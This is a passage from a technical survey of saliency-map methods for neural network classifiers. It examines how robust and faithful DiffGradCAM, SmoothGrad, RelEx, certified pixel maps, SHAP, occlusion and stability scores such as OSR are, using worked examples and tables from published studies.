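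The mean variant gives every other class equal weight, even those with almost no chance of being chosen. Suppose the logits are (6, 5, −8), so the third class has a probability below one in a million. Subtracting 2x₃ from the third logit, with x₃ between 0 and 1, leaves all the probabilities practically unchanged. But it adds x₃ to Δ for the first class, so the gradient of Δ gives x₃ a score of 1. With the log-sum-exp variant, the score of x₃ stays below 0.00001.

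Piland and colleagues nevertheless recommend the mean variant as the default, partly because its maps match Grad-CAM's on ordinary models. They compared the maps on 5,000 ImageNet images and four pre-trained networks, with scores scaled from 0 to 1. The mean squared difference from Grad-CAM was below 0.001 on every network for the mean variant, and between 0.006 and 0.085 for the log-sum-exp variant.

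This match is an advantage only if Grad-CAM's maps were right. It probably comes from how the networks learn. With the usual loss, a training step that adds to the final-layer weights of one class subtracts the same total from the weights of the others. The average logit therefore depends little on the input, and subtracting it changes little. If this is right, the shared term is small in ordinary ImageNet classifiers and matters mainly in models that someone has tuned.

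Piland and colleagues then fine-tuned the four networks to give misleading maps and measured how much each method's maps changed. The table gives the mean squared difference between the maps of the clean and tuned networks on the same 5,000 images. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each grid position separately, and EigenCAM ignores the class.

| Method | DenseNet | ResNet | Inception | ConvNeXt |
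| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
| DiffGradCAM, mean | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |
| DiffGradCAM, log-sum-exp | 0.105 | 0.080 | 0.113 | 0.081 |
| EigenCAM | 0.072 | 0.068 | 0.051 | 0.173 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.035 | 0.148 |

The mean variant's maps moved much less than Grad-CAM's on three of the networks and slightly more on ConvNeXt. The shared term can't fully explain these differences. Grad-CAM++ explains a single logit, so it doesn't cancel the term, but its maps moved less than the mean variant's on DenseNet and Inception. The log-sum-exp variant cancels the term, but its maps moved about as much as Grad-CAM's on DenseNet.

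The same tuned networks were used to produce the maps for every method, and Piland and colleagues describe no tuning aimed at DiffGradCAM. The table therefore shows how well manipulation carries over to methods it may not have targeted. Someone trying to mislead users of DiffGradCAM would target it directly, and the example with the improbable third class suggests that this could work against the mean variant. As with the low R values for LRP, a small change may only mean that nobody has searched properly for a larger one.

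An unchanged map also isn't necessarily correct, since the tuned networks may now use different evidence. Piland and colleagues decided against deletion tests, reasoning that these measure something other than resistance to manipulation, so the ImageNet results include no check of faithfulness.

They did compare maps by eye on a smaller task, telling real irises from six kinds of fake or abnormal ones. A network trained to give misleading maps was about as accurate (0.977) as one trained using human annotations (0.972). The first network's Grad-CAM maps were misleading, but its DiffGradCAM maps still highlighted features that looked relevant.

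DiffGradCAM takes about 50 milliseconds per map, no longer than Grad-CAM, so there is little reason to keep explaining a single logit of a softmax classifier. It is less clear what to subtract from that logit. The log-sum-exp variant is better justified in theory, but its maps changed more on most of the tuned networks.

### Averaging over nearby inputs

Using logit differences doesn't help when the model's output has tiny ripples, because the differences can have ripples too. SmoothGrad reduces the effect of the ripples. Its map is the exact gradient of a different function, the model's average output when random noise is added to the input.

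For the model f(x) = |x|, the gradient at x = 0.05 is 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, about 31% of the noisy copies fall below zero, where the slope is −1, so SmoothGrad gives about 0.38. This is the average slope around 0.05 rather than the slope at that point. If we define the correct map r as that average, at a stated noise level, SmoothGrad is correct for every model, apart from sampling error. The noise level is then part of the definition of r, as the baseline is for Integrated Gradients.

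*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) calls the smoothed function a surrogate and argues that Grad-CAM uses one too. It also questions whether the grain in an ordinary gradient map is noise. ReLU networks can react sharply to single pixels, and when they do, a grainy map is accurate and smoothing hides the model's real sensitivity.

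To measure what smoothing removes, Mehrpanah and colleagues split a map into coarse and fine patterns and calculate its expected frequency, which is higher when fine patterns are stronger. The "explanation gap" is the drop in expected frequency from the original model's map to the surrogate's. A large gap means that a method has discarded much of the detail. But a map with a gap of zero could still be unfaithful, because it could have the right amount of fine detail in the wrong places. They get smoother maps by training networks with a smoother activation function, which is model adaptation.

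A little smoothing can make saliency maps both more stable and more faithful. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) increased SmoothGrad's smoothing radius from 0.1 to 2.0 on MNIST, and the maps became steadily less sensitive to changes in the input. Their infidelity, the error in predicting the effect of changing the input, first fell and then rose, so the most stable maps were not the most faithful. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) calls the trade-off between faithfulness and stability inevitable, citing work by Tan and Tian. This makes sense for a model whose behaviour changes abruptly, since a faithful map has to change abruptly too.

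*Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* (Lim, Lee and Kim, 2021) presents another way to average over nearby inputs. The method, RelEx, leaves the model unchanged and searches for one mask that works on many noisy copies of an image. The mask has a value from 0 to 1 for each pixel, and RelEx multiplies the image by these values. The search favours masks that are small overall, keep the masked copies in the chosen class, and leave the rest of the image unrecognisable as that class. Lim and colleagues derive a trade-off here as well. Smaller masks hold up under larger changes but preserve the prediction less accurately.

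RelEx was tested on images altered to make a ResNet-50 give the wrong answer. The relevance score combines how well the highlighted region preserves the original class with how much removing that region lowers the class's score. A perfect relevance score is 1. On an ordinarily trained network, RelEx scored between 0.94 and 0.97, and no other method scored above 0.18. On an adversarially trained network, RelEx fell from 0.78 to 0.56 as the alterations grew, while the next-best score fell from 0.58 to 0.16.

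These results are much weaker as evidence of faithfulness. RelEx optimizes its masks for almost exactly what the relevance score measures, whereas methods such as the gradient don't optimize for it at all. RelEx's masks also recover the class that the network would have predicted before the alteration, but someone who wants to know why the network gave its wrong answer needs a saliency map for that answer.

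Another experiment by Lim and colleagues suggests that the masks can create evidence. They took 400 CIFAR-10 images of a single class and used RelEx to explain each of the ten classes. The masked images scored close to 1 for every class. They take this to show that RelEx can find the evidence for any class as long as the image contains some, but pictures of one kind of object are unlikely to contain strong evidence for all nine others. The search has probably found masks that make the network respond as if the class were there.

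### What a certificate guarantees

Testing particular changes to an image can't rule out that some other small change would alter the saliency map. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that covers every change up to a stated size.

*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) introduces a certificate for the K highest-scoring features of a smoothed map. When K = 100, for example, if the gap between the 80th and 120th highest scores is large enough, then with a probability chosen in advance, at least 80 of the top 100 features will stay in the top 100 after any permitted change. The guarantees for ordinary SmoothGrad were too weak, so the paper presents a version that sparsifies each noisy map before averaging.

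A guarantee about overlap doesn't identify the stable pixels. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify pixels one at a time, and their procedure works with any saliency method:

1. Add random noise to 100 copies of the image and compute a map for each copy.
2. In each map, label the highest-scoring K% of pixels important and the rest unimportant.
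3. Give each pixel the label it has under more than a share τ of the noise, as estimated from the copies, and abstain if neither label reaches that share.

The certificate covers changes to the image of length up to

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. With the usual settings, σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, R is 0.15 × 0.67, or about 0.10. The confidence level is 99.9%, since 100 copies give only an estimate of the share.

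The guarantee works because a small change to the image shifts its noisy copies only slightly. If a pixel counts as important in more than 75% of the noisy copies of the original image, it must still count as important in more than half of those of the changed image. The majority label therefore doesn't flip. Anani and colleagues state the stronger result that the certified label stays the same, but a share of 76% could fall to about 52%, and the procedure would then abstain.

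The robustness result applies only to the smoothed, two-valued map, and the original map may still change a great deal. The two labels also hide differences in importance, so a pixel that just reaches the top K% looks the same as the highest-scoring pixel in the image. Using several values of K recovers some of this detail.

The certified changes are also small. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image has 150,528 values, so a change of length 0.10 spread evenly over them moves each by about 0.00026. If the values run from 0 to 1, this is about a fifteenth of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. A larger radius requires more noise or a higher threshold, and more noise led to more abstentions for most methods.

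Anani and colleagues certified maps from 12 saliency methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images. At the input layer, the procedure abstained on nearly every pixel of the gradient and Integrated Gradients maps. LRP and RISE did best. RISE covers the image with many random masks, records the model's output for each and combines the masks into a map.

Gradient and guided backpropagation maps computed at the last spatial layer of ResNet-18 had very high certification rates. But these maps were almost constant grid patterns, and when Anani and colleagues put four images in a grid, the maps were no better than chance at picking out the image of the right class. A valid certificate can therefore establish that a map is stable under changes to the input, but not that it is correct.

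### Using only the model's outputs

Occlusion, SHAP and RISE remove parts of the input and record how the output changes. They never use the model's parameters, so functionally equivalent models get identical maps if they receive the same queries. A small change in the outputs can also produce only a small change in the scores, which is not guaranteed for the gradient.

Occlusion scores a feature by the difference between the model's outputs with and without it. Suppose two models differ by at most 0.01 on every input the method queries. If the first model's outputs are 0.80 with the feature and 0.50 without it, the score is 0.30. The second model's outputs could be as far apart as 0.81 and 0.49, which gives 0.32, or as close as 0.79 and 0.51, which gives 0.28. The two scores therefore differ by at most 0.02, even if the models differ by a ripple of height 0.01 that completely changes the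 gradient.

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove a general version. For occlusion, SHAP and a related method based on Banzhaf values,

‖map of f − map of f′‖ ≤ 2√d · max|f − f′|,

where d is the number of features, the distance between maps is the square root of the sum of squared differences, and the maximum is over all possible inputs. For RISE the factor is √d. Lin and colleagues warn that such bounds are often much too cautious.

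The bound is most useful when the scores are large. If removing a patch of an image lowers the output by 0.30, an error of 0.02 hardly matters. Single pixels often change the output by much less than 0.02, and errors within the bound could then change their ranking completely.

A more serious weakness is that the models must agree on the *queried* inputs. An accuracy test compares models on ordinary images, but removal methods query images with parts painted over, which are often out-of-distribution. Two models can agree on every real photograph and differ greatly on these. Lin and colleagues include this possibility in their analysis. If two models differ by at most ε in some region of inputs, a share Q of the queries falls inside it and no output exceeds B in size, then their average outputs for a given set of remaining features differ by at most

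ε · Q + 2B · (1 − Q).

With ε = 0.01, Q = 0.9 and B = 1, the limit is about 0.21, more than 20 times the limit when all the queries fall inside the region. With Q = 0 the limit is 2, which guarantees nothing, since two outputs between −1 and 1 can't differ by more than 2. Earlier studies that Lin and colleagues cite showed that models could be modified so that their use of sensitive features didn't appear in explanations from SHAP or from LIME, which fits a simple model to the original model's outputs for altered inputs.

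One remedy is to replace removed features with values that are plausible given the remaining features. The queries then look like real data, and the bound requires the models to agree only on real data. But this can make the maps less faithful. For example, the models 3x₁ + x₂ and 4x₁ agree on data where x₁ and x₂ are always equal. At (1, 1), occlusion with zeros gives the maps (3, 1) and (4, 0), which correctly shows that the second model doesn't use x₂. With plausible replacements, occlusion fills in each removed feature from the other, so the output doesn't change and both models get the map (0, 0). SHAP with the same replacements gives both models (2, 2) if the features average zero, so it attributes half of the second model's output to x₂, which that model doesn't use.

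A saliency method has what Lin and colleagues call *strong* implementation invariance if it always gives equal maps to models that agree on all realistic inputs. They suggest that this is perhaps reasonable. It is reasonable for someone who wants to know which features carry the information behind a prediction, but wrong for an auditor who wants to know which features the model uses. Plausible replacements are also hard to estimate, and they weaken the guarantee against changes to the input because they can change abruptly when the input does.

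Lin and colleagues also ran the parameter randomization test, and the removal-based methods passed. On wine-quality data, their maps lost their resemblance to the originals faster than those of Integrated Gradients or gradient times input. But neither this result nor the bound shows that the scores measure what a user wants. Occlusion correctly measures the effect of replacing one feature with a particular filler, on any model. That effect doesn't always reflect the feature's importance, because when either of two features would be enough for the prediction, removing only one changes nothing.

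### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some popular methods can't reliably answer certain questions about a model. They consider a user who wants to know how the output behaves when one feature moves within a distance δ of its current value. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would raise the predicted chance of approval. The user sees only the saliency map and has to decide which of two behaviours the output has, such as rising or falling.

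The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the model's average output over a baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of functions that each take one feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

There are two further assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary around its current value and the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. The second is that the possible models are varied enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption.

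Under these assumptions, any rule for reading the map satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Here specificity is the chance of correctly accepting the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly detecting the second, each for the least favourable model. No rule based on the map can guarantee better results than a coin toss, which achieves 0.5 for both.

A model with one input shows the reason. Let the input be x = 1 and the baseline 0, and compare

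- f₁(x) = x
- f₂(x) = 3x − 4 · ReLU(x − 0.5)

Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives both a score of 1. But raising x slightly above 1 raises f₁ and lowers f₂, which rises to 1.5 at x = 0.5 and then falls. The score depends only on the total change from the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, whatever a model's behaviour near the input, adjusting its behaviour farther away can produce any score. So a positive score doesn't mean that raising the feature raises the output, and the output can depend on a feature whose score is zero.

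The theorem concerns guarantees for all models in a class, so a method might still work well on the models people train. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. They used each method to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but on images every method was close to guessing.

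In this setting, the gradient can show how a model's output responds to sufficiently small changes. In the example, it is 1 for f₁ and −1 for f₂. Bilodeau and colleagues state this as a guarantee with a single distance for a whole class of models, which is too strong unless the class limits how sharply the models can curve. The models 0 and 100x² both have a gradient of 0 at x = 0, but at x = 0.1 the second has risen to 1. A sharp enough curve can rise to 1 within any fixed distance. The gradient is reliable for one differentiable model if the change is small enough, but the map doesn't show how small that is.

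The theorem also doesn't apply to linear models, since most saliency methods describe them correctly. The most useful way around the theorem is to query the model directly. Suppose the output can't change by more than the input does, and the user wants to know whether raising one feature by up to 0.05 ever changes the output by 0.01 or more. Testing the feature at steps of 0.01 is enough to distinguish a model whose output changes that much from one that ignores the feature, because the output can't change by 0.01 and return to its original value between two neighbouring steps. This takes five queries besides the original input.

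The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features that can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that for ten pixels, such as those of a watermark, about 20,000 queries would detect more than 90% of sensitive models with no false alarms. Their figure assumes a known limit on how fast the model's output can change, which is hard to calculate for real networks.

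The theorem doesn't rule out a method that is correct for every model. In the example, a score of 1 correctly describes how far each output rose from the baseline, and the mistake is using it to answer a question about small changes near x = 1. The theorem does give a strong reason to decide on r before choosing a method, and it rules out Integrated Gradients and SHAP as general methods for answering questions about local behaviour.

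*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, which applies to much simpler functions. It shows that separate scores for each feature can fail even with a single group of correlated features, and it proposes scoring groups of features instead. For x₁x₂, a group score can show that the two features matter together, which two separate scores can't. This leaves more scores to read, because the number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of features.

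Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach a broader conclusion that also applies to the gradient. They start with all the models that would give the observed prediction and keep only those that would also give the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original one. A set's complexity is roughly how well its models could fit random labels. If the model could be any differentiable function, a gradient at one point isn't informative, because the function can still do almost anything elsewhere. SHAP scores aren't informative about decision trees of unlimited depth.

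This is a demanding standard, and an explanation can be correct without meeting it. An accurate statement about how a classifier responds to one patient's scan is useful to that patient's doctor, even if the doctor can infer almost nothing from it about how the classifier behaves on other scans. Günther and colleagues' objection is much more serious for an auditor who wants to draw wider conclusions from a few maps.

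Gradients become informative if the model is known to have small gradients and little curvature, and SHAP scores become informative if the trees are shallow. Another option is to leave the model as it is and supplement the saliency map with an assurance that the same explanation holds throughout a region around the input. Pixel certificates partly do this, but they cover only a very small region and apply only to the smoothed labels.

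## Scoring robustness by small changes to the input

Because certificates cover only tiny changes, most studies measure input stability by experiment. They change an input slightly, compute a new saliency map and compare it with the original map. The result depends on which changes they try, how they compare the maps and how the model behaves near the input.

### Three common scores

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use a local Lipschitz estimate, which is the largest change in the map relative to the change in the input:

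L(x) = max ‖g(f, x) − g(f, x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within a distance ε of x.

The double bars stand for length. To find the maximum, they used Bayesian optimization, which chooses each new x′ based on the results so far. It doesn't need derivatives of the saliency method, which are often unavailable. They allowed 200 steps per input, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. In a dataset about criminal defendants, the features were categories, so tiny changes made no sense. There, they compared each person only with similar people in the test set.

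The Lipschitz estimate can grow without limit for the gradient of a ReLU network. For ReLU(x₁), two inputs 0.0001 apart on either side of the jump in slope give a ratio of 10,000, and closer inputs give a larger one. Maximum sensitivity avoids this problem by leaving out the division:

S(x) = max ‖g(f, x) − g(f, x′)‖, over all x′ within a distance r of x.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) proposed this score in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. An earlier version of their paper, *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, estimates the score by trying randomly chosen x′. Random sampling can miss the worst x′, so the estimate may be too low but never too high.

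Top-k overlap ignores the size of the scores and looks only at which features rank highest. If Tₖ(x) is the set of the k highest-scoring features at x, the overlap is

|Tₖ(x) ∩ Tₖ(x′)| / k.

A tester chooses x′ either at random or by searching for a small change that lowers the overlap.

The earlier example of 0.5x₁ + x₂, with and without the ripple 0.01·sin(100x₁), shows how much all three scores depend on the model. The gradient is exact for both functions, but its maximum sensitivity is 0 without the ripple and up to 2 with it. The table compares the gradient with Integrated Gradients (with a baseline of zero) at the input (0, 1), for changes of length up to 0.1. The overlap is the lowest that any of these changes produces, with k = 1.

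| Model | Method | Lipschitz estimate | Maximum sensitivity | Top-1 overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without ripple | Gradient | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Without ripple | Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| With ripple | Gradient | 72 | 2 | 0 |
| With ripple | Integrated Gradients | 1.5 | 0.10 | 1 |

The gradient is the more stable of the two methods on the plain model but by far the less stable on the rippled model, as measured by both the Lipschitz estimate and maximum sensitivity. The methods are the same on both models, so the scores depend on the model as well as the method, and a ranking of methods on one model may not hold on another.

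### Whether an unstable model should have stable maps

Suppose a classifier's output really does change erratically near an image. Researchers disagree about whether its saliency map should change too.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want explanations to be stable for two reasons. An explanation of one input should remain valid for nearby inputs, and a stable explanation can be used in place of the model to predict its output for those inputs. They make an exception for debugging, as described earlier. But someone who wants to understand both the classifier and what it predicts, such as a disease, needs a map of the evidence the classifier uses consistently. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think this map may have to be even more stable than the model.

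Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, reply that a map should change wherever the model's behaviour changes, since its purpose is to represent that behaviour. Yeh and colleagues raise a similar objection in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, that lowering a map's sensitivity may make it less faithful and push it toward a map that never changes, which gets the best possible sensitivity score.

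In *Don't Get Me Wrong*, Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022) argue that saliency maps should be as robust as the model itself, and they recommend evaluating the two together. But their own robustness score measures only how much the map changes.

Much of this disagreement is about whether the correct map r should measure the effect of very small changes at x or a steadier average over nearby inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* makes a similar distinction and concludes that stability and fidelity aren't strictly opposed. A stability score can't determine which r a user needs, and unless r is specified, it can't show whether a change in the map is an error.

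Agarwal and colleagues tried to take the model's behaviour into account by dividing the change in the map by a change inside the model or in its output. One of their scores, relative output stability, is the largest value of

‖(g(f, x) − g(f, x′)) / g(f, x)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖,

where h gives the logits and x′ must be close to x and have the same predicted class. A small minimum value keeps the second denominator from reaching zero. Another of their scores uses the activations of a hidden layer instead of the logits, because a network can reach the same prediction for two neighbouring inputs in different ways.

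The division inside the first pair of bars applies to each feature separately, so the score measures percentage changes. This allows comparisons between methods whose scores differ greatly in size. But a change from 0.001 to 0.002 then counts as much as a change from 1 to 2. If a feature's original score is zero, the ratio is infinite or undefined, although zero is the correct score for a feature the model ignores.

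Dividing by the logits doesn't remove the model's influence either. In the ripple example, moving x₁ from 0 to 0.031 changes its gradient score from 1.5 to −0.5, a change of 133%, while the output changes by 0.016. The ratio of these two changes is about 85, compared with 0 on the plain model.

Agarwal and colleagues tested seven methods, one of which assigned scores at random, on three tabular datasets about credit, bail and income. They computed maps for 100 people per dataset and for 50 slightly changed copies of each person's data. SmoothGrad was the most stable method on average. Löffler and colleagues ran their tests on time series, such as readings from a motion sensor, and found that SmoothGrad was among the less stable methods, while LRP, Grad-CAM and a version of SHAP were more stable. The two studies used different robustness scores, models and data, so we can't tell which difference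 changed SmoothGrad's ranking.

### Fragility that comes from the distance measure

Top-k overlap can make a map look fragile when it has barely moved. Suppose the highest-scoring pixels form a vertical line one pixel wide, and a small change in the input shifts the line one pixel to the right. The overlap is then zero, even though a person would hardly notice the shift.

Kamath and colleagues found that random changes to an image could appear as damaging by this measure as changes designed to disturb the map. They therefore propose locality-sensitive scores, which also count near matches. For a window size w, the score is the share of one map's top k pixels that lie within a (2w + 1) by (2w + 1) square centred on any of the other map's top k pixels. In the example of the line, w = 1 gives a perfect score. In one photograph of a flower, a deliberate change lowered the top-1,000 overlap of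 the Integrated Gradients maps to 0.14. With w = 2, the score was 0.40 or 0.62, depending on which map's pixels the squares were centred on.

The choice of measure also affects comparisons between models. As described earlier, adversarial training seemed to make several methods less stable under random noise on ImageNet. The next table shows the same experiment with top-k overlap and with squares of 7 by 7 pixels.

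| Method | Ordinary training, top-k | Adversarial training, top-k | Ordinary training, 7 by 7 | Adversarial training, 7 by 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 38% | 17% | 79% | 72% |
| Integrated Gradients | 26% | 19% | 71% | 73% |
| DeepLIFT | 29% | 56% | 76% | 97% |
| LRP | 10% | 24% | 25% | 41% |

The large drop for the gradient shrinks to seven points, and the drop for Integrated Gradients becomes a slight rise. Much of the apparent harm from adversarial training may therefore have come from small shifts in position.

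The larger squares also make agreement by chance much more likely. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the top 1,000 pixels of two random maps would overlap by about 2%. If each of one map's top pixels has a 7 by 7 square around it, the squares cover about 60% of the image, so about 60% of the other map's top pixels fall inside them. If the experiment used k = 1,000, as Kamath and colleagues did elsewhere on ImageNet, a score of 79% for a grainy gradient map is much less impressive than it looks. Another of their scores makes chance agreement even more likely, because it selects top pixels that are spread out over the image. This raised LRP's result for ordinary training from 25% to 75%.

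Kamath and colleagues also asked people to compare maps of flower photographs before and after a change to the image. They report that 70% of the answers agreed with the locality-sensitive score and 30% with top-k overlap. But they counted an answer as agreeing with the locality-sensitive score if the person found the two maps different and both related to the image, or preferred the map of the changed image. So the survey is weak evidence that people saw the maps as the same.

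Distances between raw scores have a different problem, because they depend on how much of the image a map highlights. Suppose a map gives 10,000 pixels a score of 1 and the rest 0, and after a change in the input it highlights 10,000 other pixels instead. The Euclidean distance between the two maps is √20,000, or about 141. If the map highlights only 100 pixels, the distance is √200, or about 14, although this map has also changed completely.

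### Natural and deliberate noise in medical images

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues compared ten saliency methods on pictures of skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays of children, using four convolutional networks and four vision transformers. They tested both natural and deliberate noise. The natural noise was lower contrast, JPEG compression or speckle, a grainy distortion that sensors can cause. The deliberate noise changed each pixel by at most 2/255 of its range and was designed to alter the saliency map without altering the prediction.

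They used three measures. The first is the raw distance between the maps, and the second is SSIM, a measure of visual similarity common in parameter randomization tests. For the third, which they call agreement, they averaged each map over 3 by 3 pixel squares, scaled the scores to sum to 1 and compared the results as probability distributions. SSIM and agreement equal 1 for identical maps.

The table gives their results for a ResNet-50 on skin lesions. Grad-CAM++ and SmoothGrad were among the most robust methods for convolutional networks.

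| Noise | Model accuracy | Method | Agreement | SSIM | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deliberate | 91% | Grad-CAM++ | 0.62 | 0.53 | 50.1 |
| Deliberate | 91% | SmoothGrad | 0.78 | 0.62 | 9.5 |
| Lower contrast | 90% | Grad-CAM++ | 0.94 | 0.95 | 9.3 |
| Lower contrast | 90% | SmoothGrad | 0.77 | 0.62 | 9.5 |
| JPEG compression | 77% | Grad-CAM++ | 0.83 | 0.78 | 25.9 |
| JPEG compression | 77% | SmoothGrad | 0.77 | 0.61 | 9.6 |
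| Speckle | 73% | Grad-CAM++ | 0.83 | 0.78 | 25.3 |
| Speckle | 73% | SmoothGrad | 0.75 | 0.61 | 9.6 |

Under deliberate noise, SmoothGrad did better than Grad-CAM++ on every measure. Under JPEG compression and speckle, Grad-CAM++ did better on agreement and SSIM but worse on distance, probably because it highlights broad regions, as in the example with 10,000 pixels. The ranking of two methods designed for transformers also depended on the measure. On JPEG-compressed skin images with a standard vision transformer, LibraGrad scored higher than AttnLRP on agreement (0.79 to 0.59) but lower on SSIM (0.42 to 0.76).

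Some of the saliency maps should have changed, because compression must have changed many of the ResNet-50's predictions. Its accuracy was 91% on clean images and 77% on compressed ones. Lowering the contrast hardly affected accuracy, so those results are easier to interpret, though the model may still have used different image features.

SmoothGrad's results were almost the same for all four kinds of noise, possibly because they mostly reflect the random noise that SmoothGrad itself adds. Two SmoothGrad maps of the same unchanged image also differ, and if they differ by about this much, the table shows little about how SmoothGrad responds to changes in the image. Comparing repeated runs on the unchanged image would settle the question.

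Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, make this kind of comparison for other methods. They ran LIME, SHAP and DiCE, a method based on random changes to the input, 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four tabular datasets. They then measured how far down the feature ranking one can go before different features' scores overlap too much between runs. SHAP generally did best, and on two datasets its scores were practically identical in every run.

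The model and the input stay fixed, so the variation between runs comes from the method. But Conti and colleagues' score still depends on the model. If a model uses two features almost equally, a little randomness can swap them in the ranking. A method with no randomness and no tied scores always passes, even if its map is wrong.

The network also affected the scores on medical images. With deliberate noise added to images of skin lesions, Grad-CAM++ had a higher SSIM than DeepLIFT on ResNet-50 (0.53 against 0.47) and DenseNet-121 (0.48 against 0.38). DeepLIFT scored higher on VGG-16 (0.50 against 0.42) and ConvNeXt (0.44 against 0.23), although all four networks were between 91% and 95% accurate on these images.

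### Choosing inputs with similar logits

In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) tried to score the saliency method separately from the model. They object that existing tests treat inputs that look alike as similar, even when the model treats them very differently. In one example, adding random noise between −0.05 and 0.05 to an image made the model misclassify about half of the noisy copies, and slightly stronger noise, up to 0.06, raised this to 85%. A saliency map that changes between such copies may correctly reflect the model's instability.

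Other researchers have also looked for a better choice of x′. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, use changed inputs that resemble the observed data, so that a tabular model isn't tested on implausible combinations of values. Kiourti and colleagues use the model's output instead. If y is the predicted class and F_y its logit, x′ counts as similar to x when

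|F_y(x) − F_y(x′)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ρ.

Their score, output similarity-based robustness (OSR), is the average change in the map over these similar inputs:

OSR(x) = average of ‖g(f, x) − g(f, x′)‖.

A lower score means a more robust method. Relative output stability, an earlier measure, also uses the logits, but it divides the change in the map by the change in the logits, while OSR uses the logits to select the inputs.

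To find similar inputs, Kiourti and colleagues train a generative adversarial network. Its generator turns random numbers into images, and its discriminator learns to tell these from real images. Here the "real" images are about 1,500 copies of x, so the generator learns to produce images that resemble x. Extra terms in the generator's loss are meant to keep the logit within δ of the original and the predicted class the same. The classifier stays fixed during training. Each image needs its own generator, which takes about 46 seconds to train for a small CIFAR-10 photograph and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

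However, the loss printed in the paper doesn't match the definition. The term for the logit is

|F_y(x) − F_y(x′) − δ| if F_y(x) − F_y(x′) < δ, and 0 otherwise.

With δ = 5, the value used for the example images, a generated image with exactly the same logit as the original gets a penalty of 5, while images whose logits are 5 or 20 lower get none. The definition instead requires no penalty for differences up to 5 and a growing penalty beyond that. The printed term for keeping the class also has a problem, because it contains only the classifier's output for the generated image and doesn't refer to the original class.

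These may be misprints. Kiourti and colleagues report that the generated images had logits within δ of the original, and that the differences weren't all near δ. But the rest of the loss could also have kept the differences small, so this doesn't show which formula they used. The loss also doesn't enforce the limit ρ on the distance between images. They rely on the copies of x to keep the generated images close, and acknowledge that some are not close numerically.

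To test whether OSR depends on how well a model is trained, they trained two models on each of three datasets, one well and one badly. The badly trained models had the same settings but went through the training data only once or twice.

| Dataset | Well-trained model | Badly trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 99.1% | about 69% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.9% | 56.9% |
| Chest X-rays | 94.5% | 76.5% |

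Kiourti and colleagues ranked up to eight saliency methods on each model, including the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT. OSR gave the same order for the well-trained and the badly trained model. The order changed under a version of sensitivity that compares each input with nearby training images of the same class. Integrated Gradients ranked last on the well-trained CIFAR-10 model but fourth on the badly trained one, and guided backpropagation fell from third to last on the X-rays. They conclude that OSR is a more objective way to evaluate saliency methods.

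### Whether the score is independent of the model

The ripple example shows that OSR still depends on the model. Moving x₁ from 0 to 0.031 changes the output by only 0.016, and lowering x₂ by 0.016 cancels that change, so the two inputs count as similar for any δ. Yet the gradient score of x₁ differs by 2 between them. If the similar inputs spread x₁ evenly over whole ripples, the gradient's OSR is about 1 on the rippled model and 0 on the plain one. For Integrated Gradients, OSR is at most about 0.1 on both models if the inputs lie within 0.1 of the original. The ranking of the two methods therefore still depends on which model the tester uses, the problem OSR was supposed to solve.

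A model can also give two inputs the same logit because of different features. For example, the model max(x₁, x₂) outputs the larger of its two features. It outputs 1.01 for both (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01), which are almost the same input, but the first output depends only on x₁ and the second only on x₂. The gradient correctly changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so it gets a worse OSR than a method that returns (1, 1) for both inputs, even though (1, 1) is wrong for both.

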